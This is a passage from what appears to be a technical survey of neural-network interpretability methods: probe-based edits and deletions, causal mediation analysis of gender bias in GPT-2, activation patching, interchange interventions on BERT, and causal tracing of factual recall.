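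When the subject is plural, p − y is negative, so the edit helps whenever r · w is positive. The same condition holds for singular subjects, with the signs reversed. A helpful edit therefore shows that the two directions overlap, but they may be far from identical.

In the earlier toy network, for example, a probe can split its weight evenly between u₁ and u₂, although only u₁ affects the output. An edit along that direction corrects the output, even though half of the change goes into u₂. The edit is good evidence that the LSTM's output depends on something in the probe's direction, but it doesn't show that the probe has isolated what the network uses.

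Harding, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, later returned to these questions in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* and separated two claims that need different edits to test. To show that a network uses information about a property, a researcher should reduce that information on inputs the network handles well, and performance should get worse. Showing that a state misrepresents a property requires correcting the state on inputs the network gets wrong, which should improve performance.

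Harding adds conditions to both tests. The edit should affect every successful probe that could plausibly approximate how the rest of the network decodes the property, and it should leave probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Random edits of the same size can serve as a baseline. The output also has to change in the expected way. If a model assigns 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are", removing grammatical number should bring both closer to 50%. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would change the tense and provide no evidence about number.

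By this standard, the gradient edit is a partial test of misrepresentation. It corrects the state, but it uses only one probe for each vector and checks for side effects only by measuring perplexity. Testing whether the network uses the information would require deleting that information.

### Deleting the property

To delete a single probe direction, a researcher subtracts the part of the state that lies along it:

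h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w.

In the numerical example, this turns (−0.2, 0.4, 0.7) into (0.12, 0.24, 0.7). The score becomes 0 and p becomes 0.5, as they would for any other sentence. This edit can be made without knowing the correct answer for the sentence.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Null It Out* that after one classifier's direction is deleted, a new classifier can often recover the property from what remains. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier, deletes its direction, trains another on the result, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label. When they used it to remove gender from GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, because the method removes only the information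 that a linear classifier can use.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this into a test of whether a model uses a property. They studied BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. They removed a grammatical property from BERT's final vectors and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives results in percent for runs in which BERT could also see the word it was predicting.

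| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe can easily detect the start of a phrase, yet removing this information did no harm at this layer. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal (p = 0.87). The random control matters most for grammatical relations, because removing them caused severe damage but so did removing 738 random directions.

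Elazar and colleagues used a second control to check whether the deletion had removed more than the target property. They gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the final prediction step. For part of speech, word accuracy recovered to 97.3%, so the missing property can account for the drop in accuracy. For grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, which suggests that the deletion had also removed other information.

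Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, returned the method to subject-verb agreement, using BERT and the Wikipedia sentences from Linzen's team with the verb masked. Deleting grammatical number at the subject's position lowered agreement accuracy by 22 to 32 percentage points in the word vectors and the first six layers, but had no effect from layer 9 on. Deleting it at the verb's position lowered accuracy by at most 4 points up to layer 8, then by 9 to 33 points in layers 9 to 12. Removing the same number of random directions never lowered accuracy by more than 6 points, and usually had no effect.

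They also found that deleting directions learned from verbs did no damage at the subject, and deleting directions learned from nouns did none at the verb. A probe trained on both together predicted grammatical number almost perfectly, but deleting its directions had little effect at the verb. So a probe's training data can determine whether an edit changes the information the network uses. This concern also applies to LSTMs, because probes trained at one time step can fail at another.

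### Refitting the probe after deletion

Researchers often still delete only one direction. They take a large loss of accuracy as evidence that the network depends on the property, and a loss near zero as evidence that it does not. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the property, and Jiang (2026) tested that assumption in *Refit the Probe*.

The experiments used five kinds of small network, including LSTMs and GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM. Each had four layers, and the main experiments used 128 activations per position. There were three tasks: tracking whether the bits so far contain an odd number of ones (Parity), the running result of successive reorderings of three objects (S₃), and the current nesting depth in a string of brackets (Dyck-2). Jiang trained four copies of each kind of network on each task, 60 in all. After deleting one probe direction, Jiang trained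 a new probe on the edited activations, and in 58 of the 60 networks its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

An example with two coordinates shows why this undermines both conclusions. Suppose a state stores a binary value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. If the rest of the network reads the first coordinate, task performance collapses even though the state still contains y. If it reads the second, performance stays the same even though the network depends on y.

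In the same example, suppose both copies wrongly hold −1 and the gradient edit changes the first to +1. If the network uses the first copy, its output improves, which is evidence that the copy matters. If it uses the second, the output doesn't change. So Jiang's objection doesn't undermine the positive result on the LSTM, but a failed edit would not have ruled out that the network uses grammatical number.

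Jiang then applied iterative nullspace projection and measured the relative loss,

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

A loss of 100% means the network has fallen to chance. On Parity and S₃, deleting one direction had caused a loss of at most 4.9%, according to the main text. Deleting the larger subspace caused a loss of 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. An appendix lists single-direction losses of 19% and 32% for two of the Parity models, so the contrast may be smaller there. The LSTM and GRU results are below. Jiang stopped each deletion at 100 directions, and all of these networks reached that limit.

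| Task | Network | New probe's accuracy after 100 deletions (chance) | Loss, 32 probe directions | Loss, 32 random | Loss, 100 probe directions | Loss, 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | LSTM | 0.86 (0.50) | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity | GRU | 0.65 (0.50) | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| S₃ | LSTM | 0.56 (0.17) | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| S₃ | GRU | 0.35 (0.17) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
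| Dyck-2 | LSTM | 0.42 (0.09) | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Dyck-2 | GRU | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

On Parity and S₃, removing random directions did almost no damage, so these networks clearly rely on the probe directions. The Dyck-2 results are less clear, because removing any 100 of the 128 dimensions does serious damage, and removing even 32 random directions hurts the LSTM.

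None of these deletions completely removed the property, because a new probe still beat chance every time. On Parity, the LSTM lost 97% of its above-chance accuracy, but a new probe could still read the answer 86% of the time. The refitting test therefore counts against this result as well. The deletions show only that the LSTM needs the deleted directions, which is the narrower claim Jiang makes when discussing the method's limits.

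Deletion was more complete in Mamba-2, a newer type of recurrent network. On Parity, removing an average of 66 directions lowered a new probe's score to 0.52, close to chance, and reduced performance on the task by 97%. Removing random directions did not reduce performance. But in one copy of the original Mamba, a new probe scored 0.51 after 23 directions were removed, and the network still solved the task as well as before. It may store the answer in a form that linear probes cannot read, as the word vectors did with gender.

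## Causal mediation analysis of gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2, such as the higher probability it assigns to "she" than to "he" after "The nurse said that". They ran GPT-2 on two prompts that differed in one word, copied activations from the first run into the second, and measured how far the second run's output moved toward the first's. This method replaces information in the network's state, rather than deleting it to test whether the network can do without it. They defined the effect they measured using causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause affects an outcome.

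### A drug, a headache and an aspirin

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The drug can therefore affect recovery directly or through the aspirin, which is the mediator. Its manufacturer might want to know whether the drug would still work if it stopped causing headaches.

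Let Y(x, z) be a patient's outcome with drug status x (1 for treated, 0 for untreated) and aspirin intake z. Let Z(x) be the amount of aspirin the patient would take under drug status x. Pearl defines three effects, where E is the average over patients:

total effect = E[Y(1, Z(1))] − E[Y(0, Z(0))]

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, Z(0))] − E[Y(0, Z(0))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, Z(1))] − E[Y(0, Z(0))]

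For the direct effect, which answers the manufacturer's question, patients get the drug but take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, patients go without the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, had already introduced this direct effect as the "pure direct effect". The indirect effect was harder to define because a researcher can block the route through the aspirin by holding the dose fixed, but has no similar variable to hold fixed to block the direct route. Pearl's definition avoids this problem by leaving the drug status unchanged and changing only the mediator.

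The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl considers a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. The table shows when this patient recovers.

| | No aspirin, as when untreated | Aspirin, as when treated |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | no | no |
| Drug | no | yes |

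The total effect is 1, since the patient goes from not recovering to recovering. The natural direct and indirect effects are both 0, because each is the effect of changing only one of the two things the patient needs. Statisticians call this an interaction between the treatment and the mediator.

Vig and colleagues use Pearl's definition of the natural indirect effect, but some authors use the name for a different quantity. They keep the patient on the drug and take away the extra aspirin, which gives 1 for this patient instead of 0.

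### Four runs for one neuron

In the network version, the prompt takes the place of the drug, a neuron or attention head takes the place of the aspirin, and the model's bias takes the place of recovery. Vig and colleagues measure the bias by the ratio

y = p(anti-stereotypical word) / p(stereotypical word).

After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio y is about 0.14. A value of 1 would mean no preference. The intervention replaces the profession with an explicitly gendered word that goes against the stereotype. After "The man said that", GPT-2 gives "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, so y is about 13.1.

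They express each effect as a proportional change, because y varies widely between prompts. If 0 stands for the original prompt and 1 for the changed one, the formulas become

total effect = E[ y(1, z(1)) / y(0, z(0)) − 1 ]

natural direct effect = E[ y(1, z(0)) / y(0, z(0)) − 1 ]

natural indirect effect = E[ y(0, z(1)) / y(0, z(0)) − 1 ],

where E is now an average over prompts. For the nurse prompt, the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

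Finding the direct and indirect effects of one neuron takes two more runs. The researcher overwrites the neuron's value at the profession word with the value it had in the other run. In the table, the first two ratios come from GPT-2 and the last two are invented for illustration.

| Prompt | Neuron's value comes from | he/she ratio | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | nurse run | 0.14 | baseline |
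| The man said that | man run | 13.1 | total: 92.6 |
| The man said that | nurse run | 12.48 | direct: 88.1 |
| The nurse said that | man run | 0.147 | indirect: 0.05 |

In this example, setting the neuron to its value from the "man" run while keeping the "nurse" prompt raises the ratio by 5%. Most of the total effect does not pass through this neuron.

The total effect on these prompts combines the stereotype with the model's knowledge of what "man" means, so a large value is not in itself a sign of strong bias. If a model had no preference after "nurse", with a ratio of 1, but still gave 13.1 after "man", its total effect would be 12.1 because it correctly uses "he" for a man. A model that uses pronouns more reliably will therefore score higher.

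### Why a network is easier to study than a patient

The indirect effect in medicine depends on Y(0, Z(1)), the outcome of an untreated patient who takes as much aspirin as they would if treated. To find that amount, doctors would have to treat the patient, who could then no longer serve as an untreated one. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient goes through both conditions in turn, cannot separate the direct and indirect effects without special assumptions.

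Statisticians therefore estimate natural effects under assumptions about who takes aspirin and why. Pearl's main condition for the direct effect is that, among patients with the same background characteristics, the response to the drug at a given dose of aspirin is independent of how much aspirin a patient would take without the drug. This condition links what happens to a patient in two situations that cannot both occur. In *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, Robins and Richardson (2010) construct a case in which this kind of assumption gives the wrong direct effect, and no experiment on the drug, the mediator and the outcome could reveal the error.

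With a network, a researcher can run the same prompt any number of times with the same weights. The first run on "The man said that" gives the neuron's value, and a run on "The nurse said that" can then use it. The researcher calculates y(0, z(1)) exactly for every prompt, and has no need to infer it from other prompts. Several standard assumptions then become unnecessary or hold automatically:

- Medical researchers randomise treatment so that treated and untreated patients are alike. Here the two prompts are identical except for the word that the researcher changed.
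- They also worry about hidden factors that influence both the mediator and the outcome, such as a patient's general health. In a network, earlier activations do influence both the neuron and the output, but the researcher sets the neuron by hand and keeps the rest of the input fixed.
- The assumption about independence between two incompatible situations has no role, because the researcher can produce both.
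- One patient's treatment may affect another patient, as with vaccines. Separate runs of a network do not affect each other.

A NeurIPS reviewer objected that Vig and colleagues had not stated such assumptions, and suggested that residual connections might violate the assumption about hidden factors. These connections carry information from the input to the output around a neuron, so they are part of the direct effect and the calculation remains exact. The reviewer raised the paper's score after the authors replied.

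Effects that are exact for one set of prompts may still not generalize to others. The definitions also do not specify how to choose the contrasting word and the mediator, and they do not rule out interactions like the one in Pearl's patient example.

### The prompts and the total effects

For the neuron experiments, Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates, such as "The ___ said that" and "The ___ was promoted because", with 169 professions. They call the resulting 2,873 prompts the Professions dataset. They used only professions that are a single token in GPT-2. When they calculated total effects, they left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "actress".

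The attention-head experiments used sentences from Winobias and Winogender, two test sets for gender bias in how systems interpret pronouns. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". In the continuation "was caring", the pronoun refers to the nurse, and in "was screaming" it refers to the farmer. The ratio y is the probability of "was screaming", the anti-stereotypical reading, divided by the probability of "was caring", and the intervention changes "she" to "he". If the model linked neither gender to either job or continuation, the ratio would not change, so a total effect on these sentences is easier to interpret as bias than one on the Professions prompts.

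The table gives average total effects. The last row is a copy of GPT-2 Small with random weights.

| Model | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distilled | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.9 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.77 | 0.32 | 116.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.2 |
| Small, untrained | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. The Winobias figures support this better than the Professions figures, which show no steady trend. However, the researchers calculated the Winobias figures after removing sentences with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one, which left 87 of 160 sentences for GPT-2 Small. On all 160, the total effect was 0.115, less than half the reported value. Without the filter, the total effect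 still rises with model size, from 0.012 for the distilled model to 0.660 for XL.

They also compared the effects with outside evidence about stereotypes. On the Professions prompts, the logarithm of the total effect correlated moderately (0.35 to 0.45) with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is. On the pronoun sentences, the correlation with employment and text statistics was weaker, at 0.17 to 0.26.

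### Ten heads and four per cent of the neurons

Vig and colleagues tested the attention heads one at a time by taking each head's attention weights at the final pronoun from the "he" run and inserting them into the "she" run. In GPT-2 Small, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest, a pattern that was absent in the untrained model.

Vig et al. then selected a group of attention heads, at each step adding the one that most increased the joint indirect effect. Ten heads matched the effect of replacing the attention weights in all 144, and the first six selected were in layers 4 and 5. Of the three heads with the largest individual effects, one attended to the stereotypical candidate ("nurse" for "she"), another to the words just after that candidate, and the third to the anti-stereotypical candidate.

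Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the ten chosen heads may match the full effect partly because the group leaves out heads that have the opposite effect. For example, if five components have effects of +5, +4, +1, −2 and −3, the total is 5, and the largest component matches it alone. The experiment shows that a few heads are enough to produce an effect of that size, but it does not show that only a few heads are involved.

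Vig and colleagues ranked neurons by their individual effects and added the top ones in groups of 96. Replacing about 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 Small matched the effect of replacing all of them, and 57% of the selected neurons were in the word vectors or the first layer. The design of the experiment makes some sparsity inevitable, because the two prompts differ only in the profession word. Replacing all 768 numbers in the word vector for "nurse" with those for "man" in effect gives the network the other prompt, and so produces the full total effect. Vig and colleagues count the word vector as a layer, so GPT-2 Small has 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons at that position, and the 768 in the word vector, or 7.7%, are certain to be enough. The experiment showed that a well-chosen set about half that size also suffices.

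The results also depend on the contrasting word. When the researchers replaced professions with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effects in GPT-2 Medium were spread much more evenly over the layers, which they take as a sign that the model has no distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. They also note that "they" may refer to a group of other people, which makes these runs harder to interpret.

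The effect was also concentrated in a few heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other autoregressive models (models that predict text one token at a time). Results were mixed for models that fill in masked words, such as BERT and RoBERTa. There is no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words with these models, so the researchers tried six. In the large version of BERT, the effect appeared concentrated in a few heads under one scoring method but not under another. Total effects mostly grew with model size on Winobias, but on the Professions prompts they were smaller in the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa than in the base versions (1.8 against 3.7 for BERT, and 1.8 against 29.6 for RoBERTa).

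### Separate effects and joint effects

When Vig and colleagues replaced one neuron at a time in GPT-2 Small, the separate indirect effects summed to 4.0, but replacing all the neurons together gave an indirect effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons compound each other's effects. For attention heads, the sum and the joint effect differed by only 0.7% to 11.3% across the GPT-2 models, so they described heads as mostly independent.

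Much of this contrast could come from the measure. The logarithm of the ratio y is the logit difference between the two words. If two neurons each add a fixed amount to the logit difference, regardless of what the other does, then each multiplies the ratio by a fixed factor, and adding up their separate proportional changes understates their combined effect.

Suppose 100 neurons each raise the ratio by 4%, independently of one another. Their separate effects sum to 100 × 0.04 = 4.0. Their joint effect is

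1.04¹⁰⁰ − 1 = 49.5.

No neuron has amplified another in the logit difference, yet the joint effect is twelve times the sum.

More generally, if neuron i has a separate effect eᵢ and the factors (1 + eᵢ) multiply, the joint effect is their product minus 1. Because log(1 + eᵢ) is at most eᵢ, the product cannot exceed exp(Σ eᵢ). A sum of 4.0 therefore allows a joint effect of up to e⁴ − 1, or 53.6, without any interaction in the logit difference. The last column below applies this limit to each model, treating all its prompts as if they had the same sum.

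| Model | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Limit from multiplication alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distilled | 6.8 | 130.9 | 896.8 |
| GPT-2 Small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 32.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 17.2 |

Multiplication is more than enough to account for the gap in the distilled model. In GPT-2 Small, it could account for about half of the joint effect. The remaining difference is modest on a logarithmic scale, since log(1 + 112.3) is 4.7 and the sum is 4.0. In the larger models, the joint effect is further above what multiplication could account for.

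However, averaging over prompts with different effects widens the gap again. Suppose the separate effects sum to 2.5 on half the prompts and 5.5 on the other half. The average sum is still 4.0, but the limits are 11.2 and 243.7, and their average of 127.4 exceeds the 112.3 observed in GPT-2 Small. The actual prompts do vary a great deal, with the he/she ratio after "man" ranging from 3.0 to 55.4 across the 17 templates. Explaining the gaps for GPT-2 Large and XL this way would require a wider spread than in this example.

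Overlap between layers has the opposite effect. A neuron in the second layer partly passes on information from the word vector, so adding the separate effects may count the same information several times. Without interactions, that would tend to make the sum too large. The figures may therefore reflect some real synergy, especially in the larger models, but the published averages do not establish it. A direct test would compare separate and joint effects on the logit difference for each prompt. Vig and colleagues repeated their other main analyses with three alternative measures and found similar patterns, but reported this comparison only for the ratio.

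The same arithmetic makes heads look independent because their effects are small. If ten heads each raise the ratio by 1.5%, their individual effects sum to 0.15 and their joint effect is 0.16, about 7% more. Epidemiologists have long known that interaction depends on the scale used to measure effects. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, when two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both.

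### When direct and indirect effects add up

For the attention heads with the largest effects, Vig and colleagues found that the total effect was roughly the direct effect plus the indirect effect. They call this surprising, since GPT-2 is far from linear. Pearl's general relation, for effects measured as differences, is

total effect = natural direct effect − natural indirect effect of the reverse change,

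where the reverse change starts with the patient on the drug and sets the aspirin back to its untreated level. In a linear model, reversing a change reverses the sign of its effect, so the minus becomes a plus and the two effects add up. For a nonlinear network, this requires a further condition, which Vig and colleagues state as follows:

y(1, z(1)) − y(1, z(0)) = y(0, z(1)) − y(0, z(0)).

The left side is the change in the ratio that the mediator causes when the rest of the run uses the changed prompt. The right side is the change it causes with the original prompt. If they are equal, the mediator's contribution does not depend on the prompt around it, and there is no interaction. Adding y(1, z(0)) − y(0, z(0)) to both sides gives the total change on the left, and the direct change plus the indirect change on the right. Dividing by y(0, z(0)) and averaging over prompts then gives

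total effect = natural direct effect + natural indirect effect.

They checked the condition for every head on every Winobias example, after dividing both sides by the original ratio. A line fitted to the points had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, so the two sides agree well on average. The fit explained 78% of the variance, so they can still differ for individual heads and examples.

The invented neuron from the nurse example fails the condition, although it simply multiplies the ratio by 1.05 with either prompt. This adds 0.007 to the ratio with the "nurse" prompt and 0.62 with the "man" prompt, which are 0.05 and 4.4 as proportions of the original ratio. The direct and indirect effects, 88.1 and 0.05, therefore add up to 4.4 less than the total effect, even though the neuron has no interaction on the logit scale.

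Winobias effects are small enough that the direct and indirect effects nearly add up to the total, even if they combine by multiplication. If the direct route multiplies the ratio by (1 + a) and the indirect route by (1 + b), the total effect is a + b + ab. For a total of 0.25, split evenly between the routes, the ab term is about 6% of the total. For a total of 1.05, as in GPT-2 XL, it would be 18%.

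Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a further reason that applies to any smooth output measure. They define the interaction as the left side of the condition minus the right side, and prove that its size is at most the product of three quantities: how far the change of input moves the component's output, how far it moves the information that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves between the states involved. Changing "she" to "he" moves the component's output and the bypassing information only slightly, so the interaction is small. Prompts that differ more can produce larger interactions.

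Even on gender bias, small interactions can affect conclusions about individual heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by indirect effect twice, once with the rest of the run on the original input and once with it on the changed input. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.60, compared with 0.996 for a subject-verb agreement task. This is consistent with the good average fit in the earlier study, because most heads have effects close to zero, where a slight difference can change their order. Findings about the few heads with large effects are safer.

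### What changed from the LSTM studies

Vig and colleagues cite earlier causal work by Giulianelli's team, who had used a probe's gradient to edit an LSTM's state, but not the ablations by Lakretz's team. The method Vig and colleagues use differs from both in the source of the replacement value and in having a defined quantity to estimate.

Vig and colleagues gave each neuron the value it takes when the same network reads a particular contrasting prompt, so they needed neither a trained probe nor a choice of neutral value. The LSTM ablations had set units to zero, which happened to be close to a normal value for some number units and midway between two normal values for another. The gradient edit had produced a value that depended on the probe and the step size. The contrasting prompt also helps isolate the neurons involved in gender. Replacing a neuron that has the same value after "nurse"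 and "man" does nothing, whereas zeroing it might do great damage and make it look important for gender.

The total effect gives researchers a standard for comparing results. An accuracy of 48% after an ablation shows that a unit matters, but it doesn't give a fixed amount of influence to divide among the units. Mediation analysis measures how much the output changes when the input changes, and how much of that change one component reproduces. Because components interact, researchers can't treat these effects as shares of a whole, and here they sum to 4.0 while the total effect is 112.3.

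In Pearl's definition of an indirect effect, the mediator's alternative value must be the one it would have taken if the input had changed. Later researchers often use the term more loosely. Mueller and colleagues use it for the effect of giving a mediator any alternative value, including zero, so by their definition the LSTM ablations also measured indirect effects.

Vig and colleagues saw their method as a complement to the gradient edit and suggested using it to find where in a model such an edit would reduce bias. They also proposed measuring effects along specific paths, which path patching later made possible in transformers.

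## Copying activations between two runs

Vig and colleagues gave a neuron in the "nurse" run the value it had in the "man" run. Most researchers now call this technique activation patching. Other teams soon used it to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm and to search for the layers where a language model retrieves facts.

### The procedure and its score

Activation patching needs two prompts that lead to different answers. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" (answer "Rome") and "The Louvre is in" (answer "Paris"). Researchers usually use "clean prompt" for the one whose answer they want to explain and "corrupted prompt" for the other. Activations can be copied from either run into the other.

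1. Run the network on the source prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the base prompt and score the output.
3. Run the base prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the stored value from the same layer and position.
4. Score the new output and record the change.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer and position of interest.

Patching the residual stream at one layer and token position at a time gives a grid of effects. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt requires 480 patched runs.

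Raw changes are hard to compare between prompts, because some corruptions alter the output much more than others. When the clean run is the source, researchers therefore often divide the change by the whole gap between the two ordinary runs:

recovery = (M(patched) − M(corrupted)) / (M(clean) − M(corrupted)),

where M is the output score. Suppose the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching. The recovery is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean score completely. Values below 0 or above 1 are also possible.

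Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, cuts the score off at 0 and 1. This hides any component that pushes the output away from the clean answer, but it makes the uncertainty easy to calculate. With n randomly drawn prompt pairs, the average is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 pairs. The guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the average and stops when it looks good, a practice Asiaee says is common in this field.

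### Testing whether BERT follows an algorithm

Geiger, Richardson and Potts published *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* in April 2020, the same month as Vig and colleagues, whose work they cite. To test whether BERT had learned a specific algorithm, they used a version of patching that they called an interchange intervention.

Their BERT model read two sentences and judged whether the first entails the second. In each of their 2,678 examples, the sentences differ in one word, and one of the two words is more general than the other. "Holding flowers" entails "holding plants", but negation reverses the direction, so "not holding plants" entails "not holding flowers". A short algorithm solves every example:

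1. Find the relation between the two words, meaning which of them is more general.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the relation.
3. Return the result.

If BERT works this way, one of its vectors should hold the relation between the words, and later layers should use it. In the base example, "not holding plants" is followed by "not holding flowers". The second word is narrower than the first, and the answer is entailment. In a source example that goes from "pugs" to "dogs", the second word is broader. Copying the right vector from source to base should therefore change the answer to "neutral", meaning that the first sentence does not entail the second. A source that goes from "trees" to "elms" has the same relation as the base, so copying its vector should change nothing. The algorithm predicts the output for every possible swap.

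Geiger and colleagues considered 36 vectors, one for each combination of 12 layers and three positions: the two differing words and a marker at the start of the input. Probes could decode the relation from 34 of the vectors, so probing did little to narrow the search. After trial swaps, the researchers chose the layer 3 vector at the differing word in the second sentence and swapped it about 7 million times, once for every ordered pair of examples.

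BERT's outputs did not match the algorithm across the whole dataset, but a greedy search found four subsets, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, in which every swap had the predicted result. The largest subset alone gives 98 × 98 = 9,604 correct predictions. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of such subsets with more than 20 examples would have been below 10⁻⁸. Geiger and colleagues also report that many swaps within each subset changed BERT's answer. This matters because a vector with no influence on the output could pass the test in a subset where every example has the same relation.

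The largest subset contains under 4% of the examples and uses only 13 of the dataset's 69 narrower words. The experiment is good evidence that, for a group of related words, BERT uses this vector as the algorithm requires. For the other examples, BERT may store the relation elsewhere or work in another way. Geiger and colleagues claim only that BERT "partially embeds" the algorithm.

The interchange test is more demanding than measuring an average effect. In a mediation analysis, a vector counts as important if copying it changes the output a lot, but in the interchange test, a large change counts against the hypothesis whenever the algorithm predicts no change.

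### Restoring a fact after adding noise

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used patching to find the internal states that matter when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They collected 1,000 prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle".

In "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which corrupts the original prompt instead of using a second one. They added random noise to the word vectors of the prompt's subject, such as "Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary word vectors, and they repeated each run with ten different noise samples. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then ran the noisy prompt again, restored one internal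 state to its value from the run without noise, and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

The total effect of the noise was 18.6 percentage points. The table gives the largest average gain from restoring each kind of component. The last figure is the difference between two probabilities that Meng and colleagues report.

| Restored activations | Position | Gain in percentage points |
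|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 15 | last token of the subject | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs, ten neighbouring layers | last token of the subject | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten neighbouring layers | last token of the subject | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten neighbouring layers | last token of the prompt | about 8.0 |

Large effects near the end of the prompt were expected, since the model calculates its answer from the final state at the last position. The effect in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name was new. Restoring a single state there recovered almost half of the lost probability, although the rest of the subject was still noisy.

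A residual stream state contains the outputs of all earlier layers, so the first row of the table cannot show which components produced the useful information. Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at a time because restoring the output of a single MLP or attention step had almost no effect.

They also tested the MLPs by restoring a residual stream state as before while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values, so that later MLPs could not respond to the restored state. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this pattern. This suggests that the middle MLPs turn information about who or what the subject is into information needed for the answer.

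From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs store facts. When the model reaches the end of a subject's name, these MLPs add stored properties of the subject to the residual stream, and attention in higher layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. Traces of GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, showed a similar pattern.

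The averages hide differences between prompts. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" the word "Electric" did not matter. The best window of MLP layers for each prompt raised the probability of the answer to 23.6% on average, compared with 15.0% for the single best window and position across all prompts. Picking the maximum for each prompt exaggerates this gap, but the gap is also consistent with the examples, which show that the important states are not always in the same place.

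### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Meng and colleagues call the gain from restoring a state its indirect effect. The experiment would have been different if they had put a corrupted state into the clean run. Let Y(clean, corrupted) be the output score when the network reads the clean prompt but one component has its value from the corrupted run, and define the other combinations in the same way. Inserting the corrupted value into the clean run causes the loss

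Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted),

which is the natural indirect effect of the corruption. Restoring the clean value in the corrupted run instead produces the gain

Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted).

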